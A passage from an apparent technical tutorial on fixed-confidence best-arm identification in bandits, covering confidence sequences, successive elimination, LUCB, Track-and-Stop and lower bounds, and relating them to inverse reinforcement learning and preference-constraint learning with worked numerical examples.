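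E_n(θ) = √(c / (c + n)) × exp( n²(x̄ − θ)² / (2σ²(n + c)) ),

where c is any positive number fixed in advance. Solving E_n(θ) = 1/δ gives an interval of plus or minus

σ √( (n + c)/n² × [2 ln(1/δ) + ln((n + c)/c)] ).

Rewards between 0 and 1 satisfy the assumptions with σ = 1/2. With δ = 0.05 and c = 10, the three kinds of interval compare as follows.

| Pulls | Valid at one sample size (Hoeffding) | Always valid, shares of δ | Always valid, betting |
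|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±0.136 | ±0.259 | ±0.152 |
| 1,000 | ±0.043 | ±0.095 | ±0.052 |
| 10,000 | ±0.014 | ±0.034 | ±0.018 |

Permission to check after every pull roughly doubles the width with the simple repair, but adds only 12% to 32% with the betting argument.

For very long runs, Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, derive intervals that shrink in proportion to √(ln ln n / n), the fastest rate the law of the iterated logarithm allows. *lil' UCB* (2013) builds a bandit algorithm on widths of this type. Kaufmann and colleagues note that the number of samples it needs grows at the best possible rate as the gap between the arms shrinks, but that the constant in the bound is large.

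All of these intervals are valid from the first observation, which requires some knowledge of the noise, such as a known range. For cases without that knowledge, *Time-uniform central limit theory and asymptotic confidence sequences* (2021) offers approximate confidence sequences, and *Exploration in the Limit* (2026) defines a version of the δ-PAC guarantee that holds only in the limit as the minimum sample size grows. These approximate guarantees may suit a long experiment, but not a learner meant to stop after a few dozen observations.

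### Successive elimination

Even-Dar, Mannor and Mansour (2006), in *Action Elimination and Stopping Conditions for the Multi-Armed Bandit and Reinforcement Learning*, start from a rule that fixes everything in advance. It pulls each arm (4/ε²) ln(2K/δ) times and returns the arm with the highest average, which is within ε of the best with probability at least 1 − δ. Ten arms with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05 take about 24,000 pulls. (Their proof needs only half as many.)

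Their adaptive alternative, successive elimination, drops arms as soon as the data rule them out:

1. Pull every surviving arm once, so that after round t each survivor has had t pulls.
2. Compute the width α_t = √( ln(cKt²/δ) / t ), where c is a constant greater than 4.
3. Drop every arm whose average is at least 2α_t below the highest average.
4. Repeat while more than one arm survives.

(The published pseudocode repeats "until |S| > 1", which would end the loop as soon as more than one arm was left. The condition is evidently the wrong way round.)

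The t² in the width applies the 1/n² correction again, so with probability at least 1 − δ, every arm's average stays within α_t of its mean in every round. When this holds, the best arm never falls far enough behind to be dropped, and every other arm is eventually dropped because α_t shrinks towards zero.

Suppose there are ten arms, the best with a mean of 0.9 and the others with means of 0.5. With δ = 0.05 and c = 5, and if the averages match the means exactly, the learner eliminates the nine weaker arms after about 480 rounds. By then it has used about 4,800 pulls, a fifth of the number the fixed design uses, and has found the best arm rather than just one within 0.1 of it. It can stop early because it detects that the difference between the averages is much larger than the uncertainty, which the fixed design never checks.

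If one of the weak arms is raised to 0.85, the algorithm still eliminates the other eight after about 480 rounds, but it needs about 45,000 rounds to eliminate this one, and the total rises to about 95,000 pulls. The algorithm eliminates an arm with a gap of Δ once α_t falls to about Δ/2. Since α_t is roughly proportional to 1/√t, the number of rounds needed grows as 1/Δ², up to a logarithmic factor. Even-Dar and colleagues prove a bound of this form on the total number of pulls, proportional to the sum of ln(K/(δΔ))/Δ² over the inferior arms.

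They also extended the idea to MDPs with unknown dynamics and rewards. The learner drops an action in a state once the upper estimate of its Q\* falls below the lower estimate for another action in that state. It stops sampling when the upper and lower estimates are close enough to guarantee a nearly optimal policy.

### LUCB

Elimination can't be undone, so if bad luck removes the best arm, the learner may spend a very long time separating two close arms that are both wrong. Kalyanakrishnan, Tewari and colleagues (2012), in *PAC Subset Selection in Stochastic Multi-armed Bandits*, avoid this with LUCB (lower and upper confidence bounds), an algorithm that keeps all the arms until the end. LUCB can look for several of the best arms, but the version for a single best arm is enough to show how it works.

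After pulling each arm once, the learner gives every arm a lower and an upper confidence bound. The leader is the arm with the highest average, and the challenger is whichever other arm has the highest upper bound. The learner stops and returns the leader if

upper bound of the challenger − lower bound of the leader < ε.

If the stopping condition is not met, the algorithm pulls both the leader and the challenger, then checks again. These two arms are the most likely to cause a mistake, so pulling them is the most direct way to satisfy the condition.

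The challenger is not always the arm with the second-highest average. Suppose the leader averages 0.8 and another arm averages 0.6, both after 1,000 pulls, and a third arm averages 0.5 after only five pulls. The third arm could easily be the best. *Learning from Local Walks on Dynamic Graphs with Bandit Feedback* (2026) makes the same point about its own rule, which requires the leader's lower bound to exceed the upper bound of every competitor.

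In round t, the bounds of an arm with u pulls lie √( ln(5Kt⁴/(4δ)) / (2u) ) above and below its average. The constant 5/4 comes from correcting for repeated looks at the data. By Hoeffding's inequality, a relevant bound fails in round t for a given u with probability at most 4δ/(5Kt⁴). There are at most t values of u, so the probability of failure in that round is at most 4δ/(5Kt³). The sum of 1/t³ over all rounds is about 1.20, just below 5/4, so each arm's total failure probability stays below δ/K.

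LUCB returns an arm that is worse than the best by more than ε only if that arm's mean lies below its lower bound or the best arm's mean lies above its upper bound. The bounds fail in this way with probability at most δ, so LUCB is correct with probability at least 1 − δ. This proof does not depend on how the learner chose its pulls, so the stopping rule remains valid with any sampling rule, and a poor choice of pulls only makes the run longer. Any other valid confidence sequence can replace the one above. For example, *Sequential estimation of quantiles with applications to A/B-testing and best-arm identification* (2019) uses confidence sequences for quantiles to find the arm with the highest median or other quantile.

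### When an almost-best arm is enough

If two arms tie for best and ε = 0, LUCB can stop only when one arm's interval lies entirely above the other's, which requires at least one of the intervals to be wrong. With probability at least 1 − δ, no interval is ever wrong, so the learner never stops. Near-ties, such as the arms at 0.9 and 0.85, take many samples to separate. With a positive ε, the learner can stop once the intervals are narrow enough, even if they still overlap.

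Kalyanakrishnan and colleagues measure the difficulty of a problem by

H = Σ_a 1 / max(Δ_a, ε/2)²,

where Δ_a is the gap between arm a and the best arm, and the best arm's own gap is its lead over the runner-up. They prove that LUCB needs a number of pulls of order H log(H/δ) on average. For means of 0.9, 0.85 and eight times 0.5, H is 850 when ε is 0.1 or less, and 250 when ε = 0.2. Accepting an error saves pulls only where ε/2 is larger than the gap. The saving has a price too, since at ε = 0.2 the learner is entitled to return the arm at 0.85.

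The formula indicates how the number of pulls scales, but it does not predict the actual number. The constant in the proof is 292, which gives a bound of about 2.4 million pulls for H = 850 and δ = 0.05.

Adaptive stopping also doesn't always beat a fixed design when ε is the binding limit. Successive elimination can stop as soon as 2α_t is at most ε. With ε = 0.1 and the same ten arms, that takes about 24,000 pulls, as many as the fixed design, because its confidence widths have to hold in every round. Even-Dar and colleagues also give a method called median elimination, which needs on the order of (K/ε²) log(1/δ) pulls on every problem. No method can improve on that in the worst case by more than a constant factor.

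Other algorithms handle ties differently. If the user knows how many arms share the top mean, the modified algorithm in *Optimal Best-Arm Identification under Fixed Confidence with Multiple Optima* (2025) uses that number to solve the problem with the fewest possible samples. *Bayesian Fixed-Confidence Best-Arm Identification with Abstention* (2026) lets the learner stop without naming an arm if the problem looks too hard. It assumes a known prior over the means and estimates the gaps between them conservatively once one arm stands out as the leader.

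### The fewest pulls that can be enough

Garivier and Kaufmann prove a lower bound on the average number of pulls that applies to every δ-PAC strategy. Let μ be the true list of means and λ another list with a different best arm. The strategy must name μ's best arm with probability at least 1 − δ when the means are μ and at most δ when they are λ, so its data must distinguish μ from λ.

Each pull of arm a provides an average amount of evidence d(μ_a, λ_a), the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the arm's reward distributions under μ and λ. For Gaussian rewards it equals (μ_a − λ_a)²/(2σ²). If N_a is the number of pulls of arm a, the evidence has to satisfy

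Σ_a E[N_a] d(μ_a, λ_a) ≥ kl(δ, 1 − δ), where kl(δ, 1 − δ) = (1 − 2δ) ln((1 − δ)/δ).

This holds for every λ, including the one that is hardest to distinguish from μ, and the best a strategy can do is to divide its pulls so that even this λ gets as much evidence as possible. If w_a is the fraction of pulls given to arm a and τ is the total number of pulls, then

E[τ] ≥ T\*(μ) × kl(δ, 1 − δ), where 1/T\*(μ) = max over w of min over λ of Σ_a w_a d(μ_a, λ_a).

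For two Gaussian arms with the same σ, it is best to pull each arm equally often. The hardest λ moves each mean by half the gap, to the midpoint between them (strictly, just past it). Each pull then contributes (gap/2)²/(2σ²) = gap²/(8σ²), so T\* = 8σ²/gap². With a gap of 0.5 and σ = 1, T\* is 32. With δ = 0.05, kl(0.05, 0.95) is 0.9 × ln 19, or about 2.65. Multiplying T\* by this gives about 85 pulls.

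Raising the confidence level takes few extra samples compared with resolving a smaller gap. Cutting δ to 0.001 raises the bound only to about 221 samples, whereas cutting the gap to 0.1 raises it to about 2,120.

Someone who knew the gap was 0.5 could use fewer than 85 pulls. Pulling each arm 22 times and choosing the one with the higher average picks the wrong arm just under 5% of the time. If the gap is 0.1, the same procedure, with the same 44 pulls, picks the wrong arm about 37% of the time. A δ-PAC strategy needs the extra pulls because it isn't given the gap and has to be reliable in both cases.

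Kaufmann and colleagues show how much that knowledge helps when stopping is adaptive. If the learner knows the two means but not which arm has which, a classical sequential test by Wald needs about (2σ²/gap²) log(1/δ) samples, a quarter of what the best fixed-size test needs when δ is small. When the means of Gaussian arms are unknown, the best adaptive strategy needs as many samples as a fixed budget of the right size, in the limit of small δ. For rewards of 0 or 1, the fixed budget can even require fewer samples. Adaptive stopping is still valuable because choosing the right fixed budget requires knowing the gap, and an adaptive rule finds a suitable sample size without that knowledge.

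### Track-and-Stop

Garivier and Kaufmann turn their lower bound into an algorithm called Track-and-Stop. The fractions w that achieve the maximum in the formula for T\* are the ideal division of pulls. Track-and-Stop estimates them from the current averages and pulls whichever arm is furthest behind its target. Any arm with fewer than √t − K/2 pulls after t rounds takes priority, because a few unlucky early pulls could otherwise make the best arm look so poor that the learner stopped pulling it and never corrected the mistake.

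The stopping rule compares two explanations of the data for each pair of arms. One uses the best-fitting means with a at least as good as b, and the other uses the best-fitting means with b at least as good as a. The logarithm of the ratio of their likelihoods is the evidence Z that a is better. For Gaussian arms with averages x̄_a and x̄_b, where a has the higher average,

Z = [N_a N_b / (N_a + N_b)] × (x̄_a − x̄_b)² / (2σ²).

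The learner stops when the leader's Z against every other arm exceeds a threshold. If two arms are sampled equally and their sample averages equal their true means, Z after t total pulls is t × gap²/(8σ²), which equals t/T\*. The learner therefore stops after about T\* times the threshold pulls, while the lower bound is T\* times kl(δ, 1 − δ) pulls.

The learner computes Z after every pull, so the threshold must account for repeated testing. Woodroofe (1979), in *Repeated Likelihood Ratio Tests*, found that testing repeatedly without a correction can raise the error rate to several times its nominal level. For rewards of 0 or 1, Garivier and Kaufmann prove that a threshold of ln(2t(K − 1)/δ) is enough, again with any sampling rule. As δ shrinks, ln(1/δ) dominates both this threshold and kl(δ, 1 − δ), and the average number of pulls Track-and-Stop uses approaches the lower bound.

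A likelihood ratio needs fewer pulls than separate intervals because it adds up the evidence from both arms, whereas separate intervals require enough evidence from each arm alone to exclude the midpoint. For the two Gaussian arms with a gap of 0.5 and sample averages that match the true means, betting intervals (c = 10, with half of δ for each arm) separate after 175 pulls per arm, or 350 in total. A combined test multiplies the two gamblers' wealth and stops after 95 pulls per arm, or 190 in total. Park and colleagues prove that this test is valid.

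Garivier and Kaufmann used simulations to measure the difference, with δ = 0.1 and results averaged over 3,000 runs. KL-LUCB and KL-Racing are versions of LUCB and elimination that use intervals based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence (Kaufmann and Kalyanakrishnan, 2013, *Information Complexity in Bandit Subset Selection*). Chernoff-Racing is elimination with the likelihood-ratio test.

| Algorithm | Means 0.5, 0.45, 0.43, 0.4 | Means 0.3, 0.21, 0.2, 0.19, 0.18 |
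|---|---|---|
| Track-and-Stop | 4,052 | 1,406 |
| Chernoff-Racing | 4,516 | 3,078 |
| KL-LUCB | 8,437 | 2,716 |
| KL-Racing | 9,590 | 3,334 |

In the first problem, changing only the test in the elimination method halves the number of pulls. In the second, the same change saves only 8%, and most of Track-and-Stop's advantage over Chernoff-Racing comes from its sampling rule. Elimination must pull the last two arms equally often, but the ideal division in the second problem pulls the best arm about a third more often than the runner-up.

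These averages probably don't come with the proven guarantee. Garivier and Kaufmann mention a smaller threshold, ln((ln t + 1)/δ). No proof covered it, but it was still more cautious than necessary in their simulations. The ideal fractions they report for the first problem imply a T\* of about 990, so Z is about 4 after 4,000 pulls. At that point the unproven threshold is about 4.5 and the proven one is above 12. By the same arithmetic, Track-and-Stop with the proven threshold would need around 13,000 pulls, while the lower bound is about 1,740.

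### Newer thresholds

Recent work has tried to close the gap between what is proved and what seems to work. *Best Arm Identification with Unknown Post-Action Context Distribution* (2026) studies bandits in which each pull also reveals some context, and reduces the main term of the threshold from 2 ln(1/δ) to ln(1/δ), which roughly halves the number of pulls when δ is very small. *Sharp Non-Asymptotic Analysis of the Penalized Challenger in β-EB-TCI for Bernoulli Bandits* (2026) bounds the stopping time of a leader-and-challenger method at a given δ, whereas the optimality result for Track-and-Stop holds in the limit as δ approaches 0.

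Park and colleagues remove the need to derive a threshold. They consider linear bandits, among others, where each arm's mean is a weighted sum of known features, the form that Abbeel and Ng assume for the reward. Each weight vector θ gets its own e-process, which is the wealth of a gambler betting that θ is not the true vector. The learner stops when this wealth exceeds 1/δ for every θ under which another arm would be better than the leader. If the leader is the wrong arm, the true θ is one of these, so the learner can stop only if the wealth against the true θ exceeds 1/δ. Ville's inequality limits the probability of that to δ. For arms with unrelated means, the method uses pairs of arms and a threshold of (K − 1)/δ.

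Checking the data repeatedly still raises the amount of evidence needed to stop. In the single-arm formula, the factor √(c/(c + n)) accounts for this by lowering the gambler's wealth as n grows. For linear bandits, Park and colleagues derive an existing likelihood-ratio rule from their own, which simplifies the proof but doesn't make the learner stop earlier. To prove that the learner ever stops, they must also assume that the evidence against every θ some distance from the truth keeps growing in proportion to the number of pulls. This assumption fails when two weight vectors predict the same rewards for every arm, because no amount of data can distinguish them.

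## What an expert's choice reveals about reward, compared with a bandit pull

Most parts of the bandit problem have a counterpart in IRL. An arm can be either an action in a single state or a policy for the whole task.

| Bandit | One state | Whole task |
|---|---|---|
| Arm | An action | A policy |
| Pull | The expert's choice in that state | A demonstrated trajectory |
| Mean of an arm | Q\*(s, a) | Expected return of the policy |
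| Gap | V\*(s) − Q\*(s, a) | Regret of the policy |
| Recommendation | The action the agent should take | The policy the agent should follow |

*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) uses the whole-task version to turn an MDP into a linear bandit. A policy's features are its state occupancies, which measure how often it visits each state, with later visits discounted. Its return is the sum of the rewards weighted by those occupancies. The six-by-six grid has 4³⁶ deterministic policies, about 5 × 10²¹, so no learner could try them all, but their returns all depend on the same three unknown penalties for mud, water and lava.

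A bandit learner chooses an arm and receives a noisy reward from it, so the average over many pulls approaches the arm's mean reward. In IRL, the learner chooses a state, but the expert chooses the action and the learner does not observe the reward. If the expert always avoids an action, the learner has no way to request a sample of it.

A demonstration reveals far more than a pull about which action is best, because the expert compares all the actions at once. In the earlier example with one arm at 0.9 and nine at 0.5, successive elimination used about 4,800 pulls to find the best arm. A perfectly optimal expert who already knew the means would identify it in a single query.

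The recommendation differs too, since an IRL learner may have to return a reward and not just the best arm.

### One state, two actions

Suppose a state offers two actions, a and b, and let D be Q\*(a) − Q\*(b). A perfectly optimal expert chooses a every time, whether D is 0.01 or 1,000, so the learner finds out from the first choice which action is better but never learns by how much.

With only two actions, the probability that a Boltzmann-rational expert chooses a reduces to

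p = 1 / (1 + exp(−βD)), which means that ln(p / (1 − p)) = βD.

The log-odds of the expert's choice equal β times the gap D. A learner that knows β can therefore estimate D by counting how often the expert picks each action, taking the logarithm of the ratio of the counts, and dividing by β.

If D = 1 and β = 1, the expert picks the better action with probability p = 0.73. Suppose D is either +1 or −1, and the learner must determine which with a 5% chance of error. In Wald's sequential test, each choice of a adds 1 to the log-likelihood ratio and each choice of b subtracts 1. The test stops when the total passes ±ln 19 (about ±2.94), which happens once one action leads by three choices. The better action's lead grows by an average of 2p − 1 = 0.46 per query, so the test takes about six queries.

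Estimating D takes much longer. The Fisher information, which measures how precisely one query pins down D, is β²p(1 − p), or 0.197 here. After n queries the standard error of the estimate is roughly 1/√(0.197n), so an accuracy of ±0.1 with 95% confidence requires

n = (1.96 / 0.1)² / 0.197,

or about 1,950 queries.

With β = 10 and the same gap, a single choice moves the log-likelihood ratio by 10, so one query is enough to tell +1 from −1. But p(1 − p) is only 0.000045, so estimating D to ±0.1 takes about 85,000 queries. The expert makes a mistake about once in 22,000 choices, so the estimate depends on only about four mistakes. There is a 2% chance of seeing no mistakes, which would make the estimated gap infinite.

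If the size of the gap is unknown, the learner also has to rule out values of D just below zero, for which the expert chooses almost at random. The lower bound from best-arm identification then applies with p = 1/2 as the hardest alternative, so the learner needs an average of at least 2.65 / 0.111, or 24, queries for β = 1 and about four for β = 10. For comparison, the table includes pulls of two Gaussian arms with a standard deviation of 1 and a gap of 1.

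| Source of data | Better action, gap known to be 1 | Better action, gap unknown (lower bound) | Gap to ±0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pulls of the two arms | 5 | 21 | 1,540 |
| Expert with β = 1 | 6 | 24 | 1,950 |
| Expert with β = 10 | 1 | 4 | 85,000 |
| Perfectly optimal expert | 1 | 1 | Impossible |

These numbers are calculated, not measured. The last column uses a large-sample approximation and assumes the sample size is fixed in advance, so a learner that checks its interval after every query would need more samples.

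The number of demonstrations needed to estimate the gap D depends on the size of the gap, unlike the number of pulls. Each demonstration gives little information when β is close to zero, because the expert ignores the values, and the information falls off exponentially once βD is large. The most informative expert has βD of about 2.4 and picks the worse action 8% of the time. With D = 1, estimating the gap to within ±0.1 takes about 875 queries to such an expert, which is fewer than direct pulls need.

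Finding the better action can take more queries than estimating D. If D is 0.1 and β is 1, a learner that doesn't know the size of the gap needs at least 2,100 queries on average to find the better action, but only about 1,540 to estimate D to ±0.1. As D approaches zero, the first number grows without limit unless the learner has a positive target error, while the second hardly changes.

The two tasks therefore need different stopping rules. The learner should monitor the evidence for the sign of D to identify the better action, and the width of an interval for D to estimate the reward. With β = 10, a learner that waits for a narrow interval makes tens of thousands of queries after the better action has become obvious. A learner that stops after five identical choices can be fairly sure which action is better, but every gap above about 0.02 still fits the data at the 95% level.

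Bajgar and colleagues draw the same distinction for active IRL. Once the learner knows that one action is worse than another in some state, it may need no more data there to produce a good policy, even though more data would improve its estimate of the reward. Lindner (2023) argues in *Algorithmic Foundations for Safe and Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the aim should be a good policy rather than a close approximation of the true reward. That holds as long as the learner knows which policies it has to compare. If a new environment lowers the reward for action a by 0.5, the agent has to know whether D is more than 0.5, not just that it is positive.

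### Watching someone who is still learning

An expert who knows the rewards avoids bad options, which reveals little about how bad they are. Someone who doesn't yet know the rewards has to try the bad options, and an observer can learn something about how bad each one is from when that person gives up on it.

*The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) defines an "inverse bandit" problem, in which an observer sees a person's pulls but not the rewards and must infer them. It also studies an assistive version, in which a robot sees which arm the person wants and then decides which arm to pull.

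If the person already knows the rewards and merely makes random mistakes, the robot's task is easy. It can pull whichever arm the person has requested most often. Let f_i be the probability that the person requests arm i, and f\* the probability that they request the best arm. Chan and colleagues prove that the robot's total expected regret stays below

Σ_i Δ_i / (√f\* − √f_i)²,

where the sum runs over the inferior arms, however long the task lasts. For the two-action expert above with β = 1, this is about 8.8. In an ordinary bandit, by contrast, the total regret has to keep growing at least as fast as log t. The robot never needs to estimate any gap, and it doesn't need to know β.

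The same robot can fail when the person is still learning. Suppose the person knows the value of one arm but not the other, and always requests the arm that looks better so far. A few unlucky rewards can make them stop requesting the unknown arm. The robot then copies their preference, so they never see the rewards that could correct it. Chan and colleagues prove that in some bandits the person and robot have a positive chance of settling on the worse arm forever.

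A person who learns poorly can still reveal a lot about the rewards. Under the win-stay-lose-shift strategy, with rewards of 0 or 1, a person repeats an arm after a 1 and switches after a 0. They keep pulling inferior arms at a constant rate for as long as they play. But an observer who knows the strategy can infer each reward from the person's next choice, and so has the same data as someone who sees the rewards directly. With such a person, the robot can match the lowest regret possible in the ordinary bandit.

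### What exploration reveals about the gaps

Guo, Agrawal and colleagues (2021), in *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator*, ask how accurately an observer can estimate the gaps between the arms' mean rewards from a single run of a demonstrator that learns well. The observer sees T pulls without their rewards. It is given the best arm's mean, because adding a constant to every mean wouldn't change the demonstrator's behaviour, but it isn't told which arm is best.

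Their lower bound covers bandits with rewards of 0 or 1 and means between 1/4 and 3/4. For each such bandit and each inferior arm i, there is a second bandit such that every estimator has an expected error of at least

(1/16) × min(1 / √E[n_i], 1)

on one of the two, where E[n_i] is the expected number of times the demonstrator pulls arm i in the original bandit. The reason is that even an observer who saw the rewards would have only n_i samples from that arm, and an average of n samples has an error of order 1/√n. Seeing only the choices can't improve on this.

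With two arms, the demonstrator's expected regret R is the gap Δ times the expected number of pulls of the inferior arm, E[n_i]. Substituting R/Δ for E[n_i] gives an error of at least the order of √(Δ/R), so an observer can learn more when the demonstrator loses more reward while learning.

An observer can get close to this limit only by knowing how the demonstrator decides. Guo and colleagues give one estimator for successive elimination and another for UCB (upper confidence bound), which always pulls the arm whose average reward plus confidence width is highest. In their basic versions of both algorithms, the width after n pulls of an arm is √(2 ln T / n).

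Successive elimination drops an arm when its average falls two widths below the highest average. Both averages should be close to the true means by then, so the observer estimates the gap between the means as twice the width at the arm's last pull. If T is 10,000 and the demonstrator drops an arm after 300 rounds, the width is about 0.25 and the estimated gap is about 0.5.

A UCB demonstrator never permanently abandons an inferior arm, because it returns to each one from time to time. When it switches from an inferior arm to the best one, their upper bounds must be nearly equal. The difference between their average rewards is then close to the difference between their confidence widths, which the observer can calculate from the numbers of pulls. If the inferior arm has had 60 pulls and the best arm 5,000 at the last such switch, the widths are about 0.55 and 0.06, and the estimated gap is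 0.49.

Guo and colleagues prove that, for a long enough run, the expected error of both estimators is at most a constant times √(ln(E[n_i]√K) / E[n_i]). This matches the lower bound up to the constant and the logarithm. The proof is complicated because the demonstrator's choice of when to sample biases its averages and because the last switch happens at a random time.

The observer also must know the constants in the confidence widths. Without them, it recovers all the gaps up to a common factor, so it can still conclude that one arm is twice as far from the best as another. Similarly, a learner that watches a Boltzmann-rational expert without knowing β recovers the gaps between actions only up to a common factor.

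Knowing only that the demonstrator has low regret is not enough to estimate the gaps between the arms' rewards. For example, a demonstrator might pull arms at random for about T^(2/3) rounds and then commit to the arm with the highest average. Its regret per round goes to zero, but it explores the same way whatever the rewards are, so an observer learns which arm it finally chose and almost nothing about the gaps. As a rule of thumb, a good algorithm pulls an inferior arm with gap Δ about log T/Δ² times, but Guo and colleagues show that solving this for Δ gives an estimate that doesn't converge to the right value, because the constant in front of log T/Δ² varies between arms.

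In simulations of two Gaussian arms with means 1 and 1/2, the researchers averaged 100 runs of UCB at two levels of exploration. The squared error fell roughly in proportion to 1/R at both levels, as the theory predicts. With four arms, the observer's estimates were least accurate for the arms with the largest gaps, because the demonstrator pulled those arms least often. In another experiment, the researchers drew battery lifetimes under 20 charging protocols from distributions they had fitted to a mixture of laboratory data and physical simulations. The lifetime estimates improved as the demonstrator's run got longer.

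An efficient demonstrator pulls an inferior arm only about log T times in T rounds. Halving the error in that arm's estimated mean takes four times as many pulls of it, so log T must also quadruple, which turns a run of 1,000 rounds into one of 10¹². Guo and colleagues also study demonstrators that explore more, whose inferior pulls grow as T^α. With α = 0.25, halving the error takes a run about 256 times as long. They fix T in advance and don't propose a stopping rule, but their bounds suggest that waiting for an efficient demonstrator to make more mistakes would rarely be a workable way to reach a small target error.

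Petriconi, Menet and Vernade (2026), in *Learning from a Bandit Learner*, set a different target. They estimate what the demonstrator currently believes about the gaps, which may be wrong, and don't try to recover the true means. Their demonstrators choose at random, with probabilities that depend on estimated means and uncertainties. Thompson sampling, which draws a value for each arm from the posterior and pulls the arm with the highest draw, is approximately of this type. In the exact version of their model, arm a has probability

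q_a = v((μ_a − κ) / σ_a),

where μ_a and σ_a are the mean and standard deviation of the demonstrator's belief, v is a known increasing function and κ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The standard deviations depend on the pulls but not on the rewards, so an observer who knows the demonstrator's prior and the noise level can calculate them. Applying the inverse of v to each probability and multiplying by σ_a gives μ_a − κ. Subtracting one arm from another removes κ and leaves the believed gap.

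This inversion becomes unreliable when the demonstrator is confident, for the same reason that an expert with β = 10 reveals so little about D. When the probability is near 0 or 1, a small error in its estimate becomes a large error in the gap. The log-odds formula multiplies the error by 1/(p(1 − p)), which is about 5 at β = 1 and 22,000 at β = 10. Petriconi and colleagues therefore use only rounds in which the demonstrator pulls an arm other than its favourite and both arms have a probability above some threshold. A higher threshold makes the estimates more stable but leaves fewer rounds to use.

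The observer must also estimate the demonstrator's choice probabilities, since one pull doesn't reveal them. If the demonstrator updates its beliefs only between batches of pulls, the observer can estimate the probabilities by counting choices within each batch. With four arms and ten batches of 2,000 pulls, the paper's bound guarantees that every estimate is within 0.043 of the true probability, with 95% confidence. Splitting the same 20,000 pulls into batches of 500 widens this margin to 0.094. The method is therefore feasible for software that makes thousands of choices, but hard to apply to a person who gives a few dozen demonstrations.

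### Learning constraints as best-arm identification

Bandit methods apply most directly when the answer to a query is a noisy measurement of the unknown quantity. Lindner gives an example in which people compare two states with rewards between 0 and 1. If they prefer state a to state b with probability (1 + r(a) − r(b))/2, and the learner records a preference for a as +1 and for b as −1, the average answer equals the difference in reward. For a difference of 0.5, about 290 comparisons are enough to estimate it to ±0.1. Linear-bandit methods work here because the average answer is linear in the rewards, with no logarithm. The thesis proves that finding the best of a fixed set of policies from such linear measurements is a known bandit problem. But Lindner's experiments used simulated human feedback, so they don't show that real people's choice probabilities are linear in the reward difference.

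In *Interactively Learning Preference Constraints in Linear Bandits*, Lindner, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2022) study a problem where the learner knows the reward and has to learn a constraint. For example, a car manufacturer can easily measure how fast a controller reaches the destination, but needs people to judge whether the driving feels safe and comfortable. Each controller is an arm with a feature vector x. Its reward is θ·x, where θ is known, and the controller is acceptable if φ·x ≤ 0, where φ is unknown. A query returns φ·x plus noise. The learner may test unacceptable controllers in simulation, but its final recommendation must be acceptable.

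The stopping rule uses a confidence interval for each arm's constraint value. An arm is certainly acceptable if its whole interval is at or below zero, and certainly unacceptable if its whole interval is above zero. The learner can also ignore any arm that offers no more reward than the best certainly acceptable arm. It stops when every arm falls into at least one of these three groups, and returns the best certainly acceptable arm.

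Suppose a learner must find the fastest acceptable controller among three that take 10, 12 and 15 minutes. Once it has established that the 12-minute controller is acceptable, it need not test the 15-minute one. It can stop after determining whether the 10-minute controller is also acceptable. This takes fewer queries than classifying all three, just as identifying the best arm takes fewer pulls than estimating every arm's mean reward.

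Their lower bound on the expected number of queries, for Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, is

2 ln(1 / (2.4δ)) × max over x of ‖x‖² / (φ·x)²,

where x ranges over the best acceptable arm and all arms with at least as much reward. Here ‖x‖² is the variance that one query, on average, leaves in the estimate of φ·x, and it depends on how the learner divides its queries between arms. The formula has the same structure as the bandit bounds, with the distance from the constraint boundary in place of the gap between arms. With d features and a smallest distance of C, the best division of queries makes the maximum at most d/C², and some problems reach that value. With ten features, C = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, such a problem takes at least 4,240 queries.

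Lindner and colleagues propose an algorithm called ACOL (Adaptive Constraint Learning), which works in rounds and concentrates each round's queries on the arms still in doubt. They prove that it returns a correct answer with probability at least 1 − δ, and that its sample complexity matches the lower bound in the worst case, up to logarithmic factors. Each round uses only its own data, because fixing the queries before seeing the answers allows narrower intervals. The price is that the learner discards earlier answers and can't stop in the middle of a round. (As printed, the formula for these intervals takes a square root twice, which makes them too narrow. The round lengths in the algorithm fit a single square root.)

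A second version, G-ACOL, keeps all the data and checks the stopping rule after every query. It needs a confidence sequence, and the one Lindner and colleagues use is wider by a factor of about √d. In their synthetic experiments, G-ACOL with these valid intervals needed more queries than ACOL, so checking after every query didn't make up for the extra width.

The experiments test the stopping rule by running each algorithm until it stops and then checking its result. In the synthetic problems, every algorithm with a guarantee found the right arm, and ACOL came close to an ideal method that used φ to choose its queries. ACOL also found the right controller in a driving simulator with yes-or-no feedback, but it needed about 100,000 answers. Narrower intervals chosen by hand reduced this to about 1,000. These intervals have no guarantee, but in the experiment ACOL still always found the right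 controller as long as their width stayed above a certain level. The researchers could find that level because they already knew the right controller, which a user wouldn't know.

Lindner and colleagues also compared constraints with penalties in the reward. When they changed the car's goal or blocked the road, a penalty that had worked before needed a new weight, but the constraint still worked unchanged.

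Learning a constraint from demonstrations is harder than learning it from ratings. In another chapter of his thesis, Lindner infers constraints from safe demonstrations by people whose goals the learner doesn't know, and treats mixtures of the demonstrated behaviours as safe too. In a simulated road intersection, the resulting policies were consistently safe, and they earned high returns after about 200 demonstrations. But safe demonstrations show only that some behaviour is acceptable. An option that nobody demonstrates may be unsafe, or it may not suit anyone's goals. A learner with only this evidence can't rule out a better option as unacceptable, so the stopping rule that works for ratings may never be satisfied.

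## Stopping rules when the learner can query any state

A learner that doesn't know the dynamics has to estimate both the dynamics and the expert's policy, and a guarantee has to cover the errors in both estimates.

The simplest setting for proving such a guarantee is one where the learner has a generative model. For each query, the learner names a state s, an action a and a step h, and receives a sampled next state and the action the expert takes in s at step h. The learner has no prior over rewards, so the guarantee must hold for any expert reward function and any dynamics.

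### From errors in the data to errors in the reward

Every feasible reward comes from some choice of V and A in the formula given earlier. Take a reward r from the true set, keep its V and A, and put them into the formula again with the estimated policy and the estimated dynamics P̂. Call the result r̂. Let u be 1 if the expert never takes action a in state s at step h and 0 otherwise, and let û be the same quantity according to the data. Subtracting one formula from the other gives

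r_h(s, a) − r̂_h(s, a) = (û − u) A_h(s, a) + Σ_s′ [P̂(s′ | s, a) − P(s′ | s, a)] V_{h+1}(s′).

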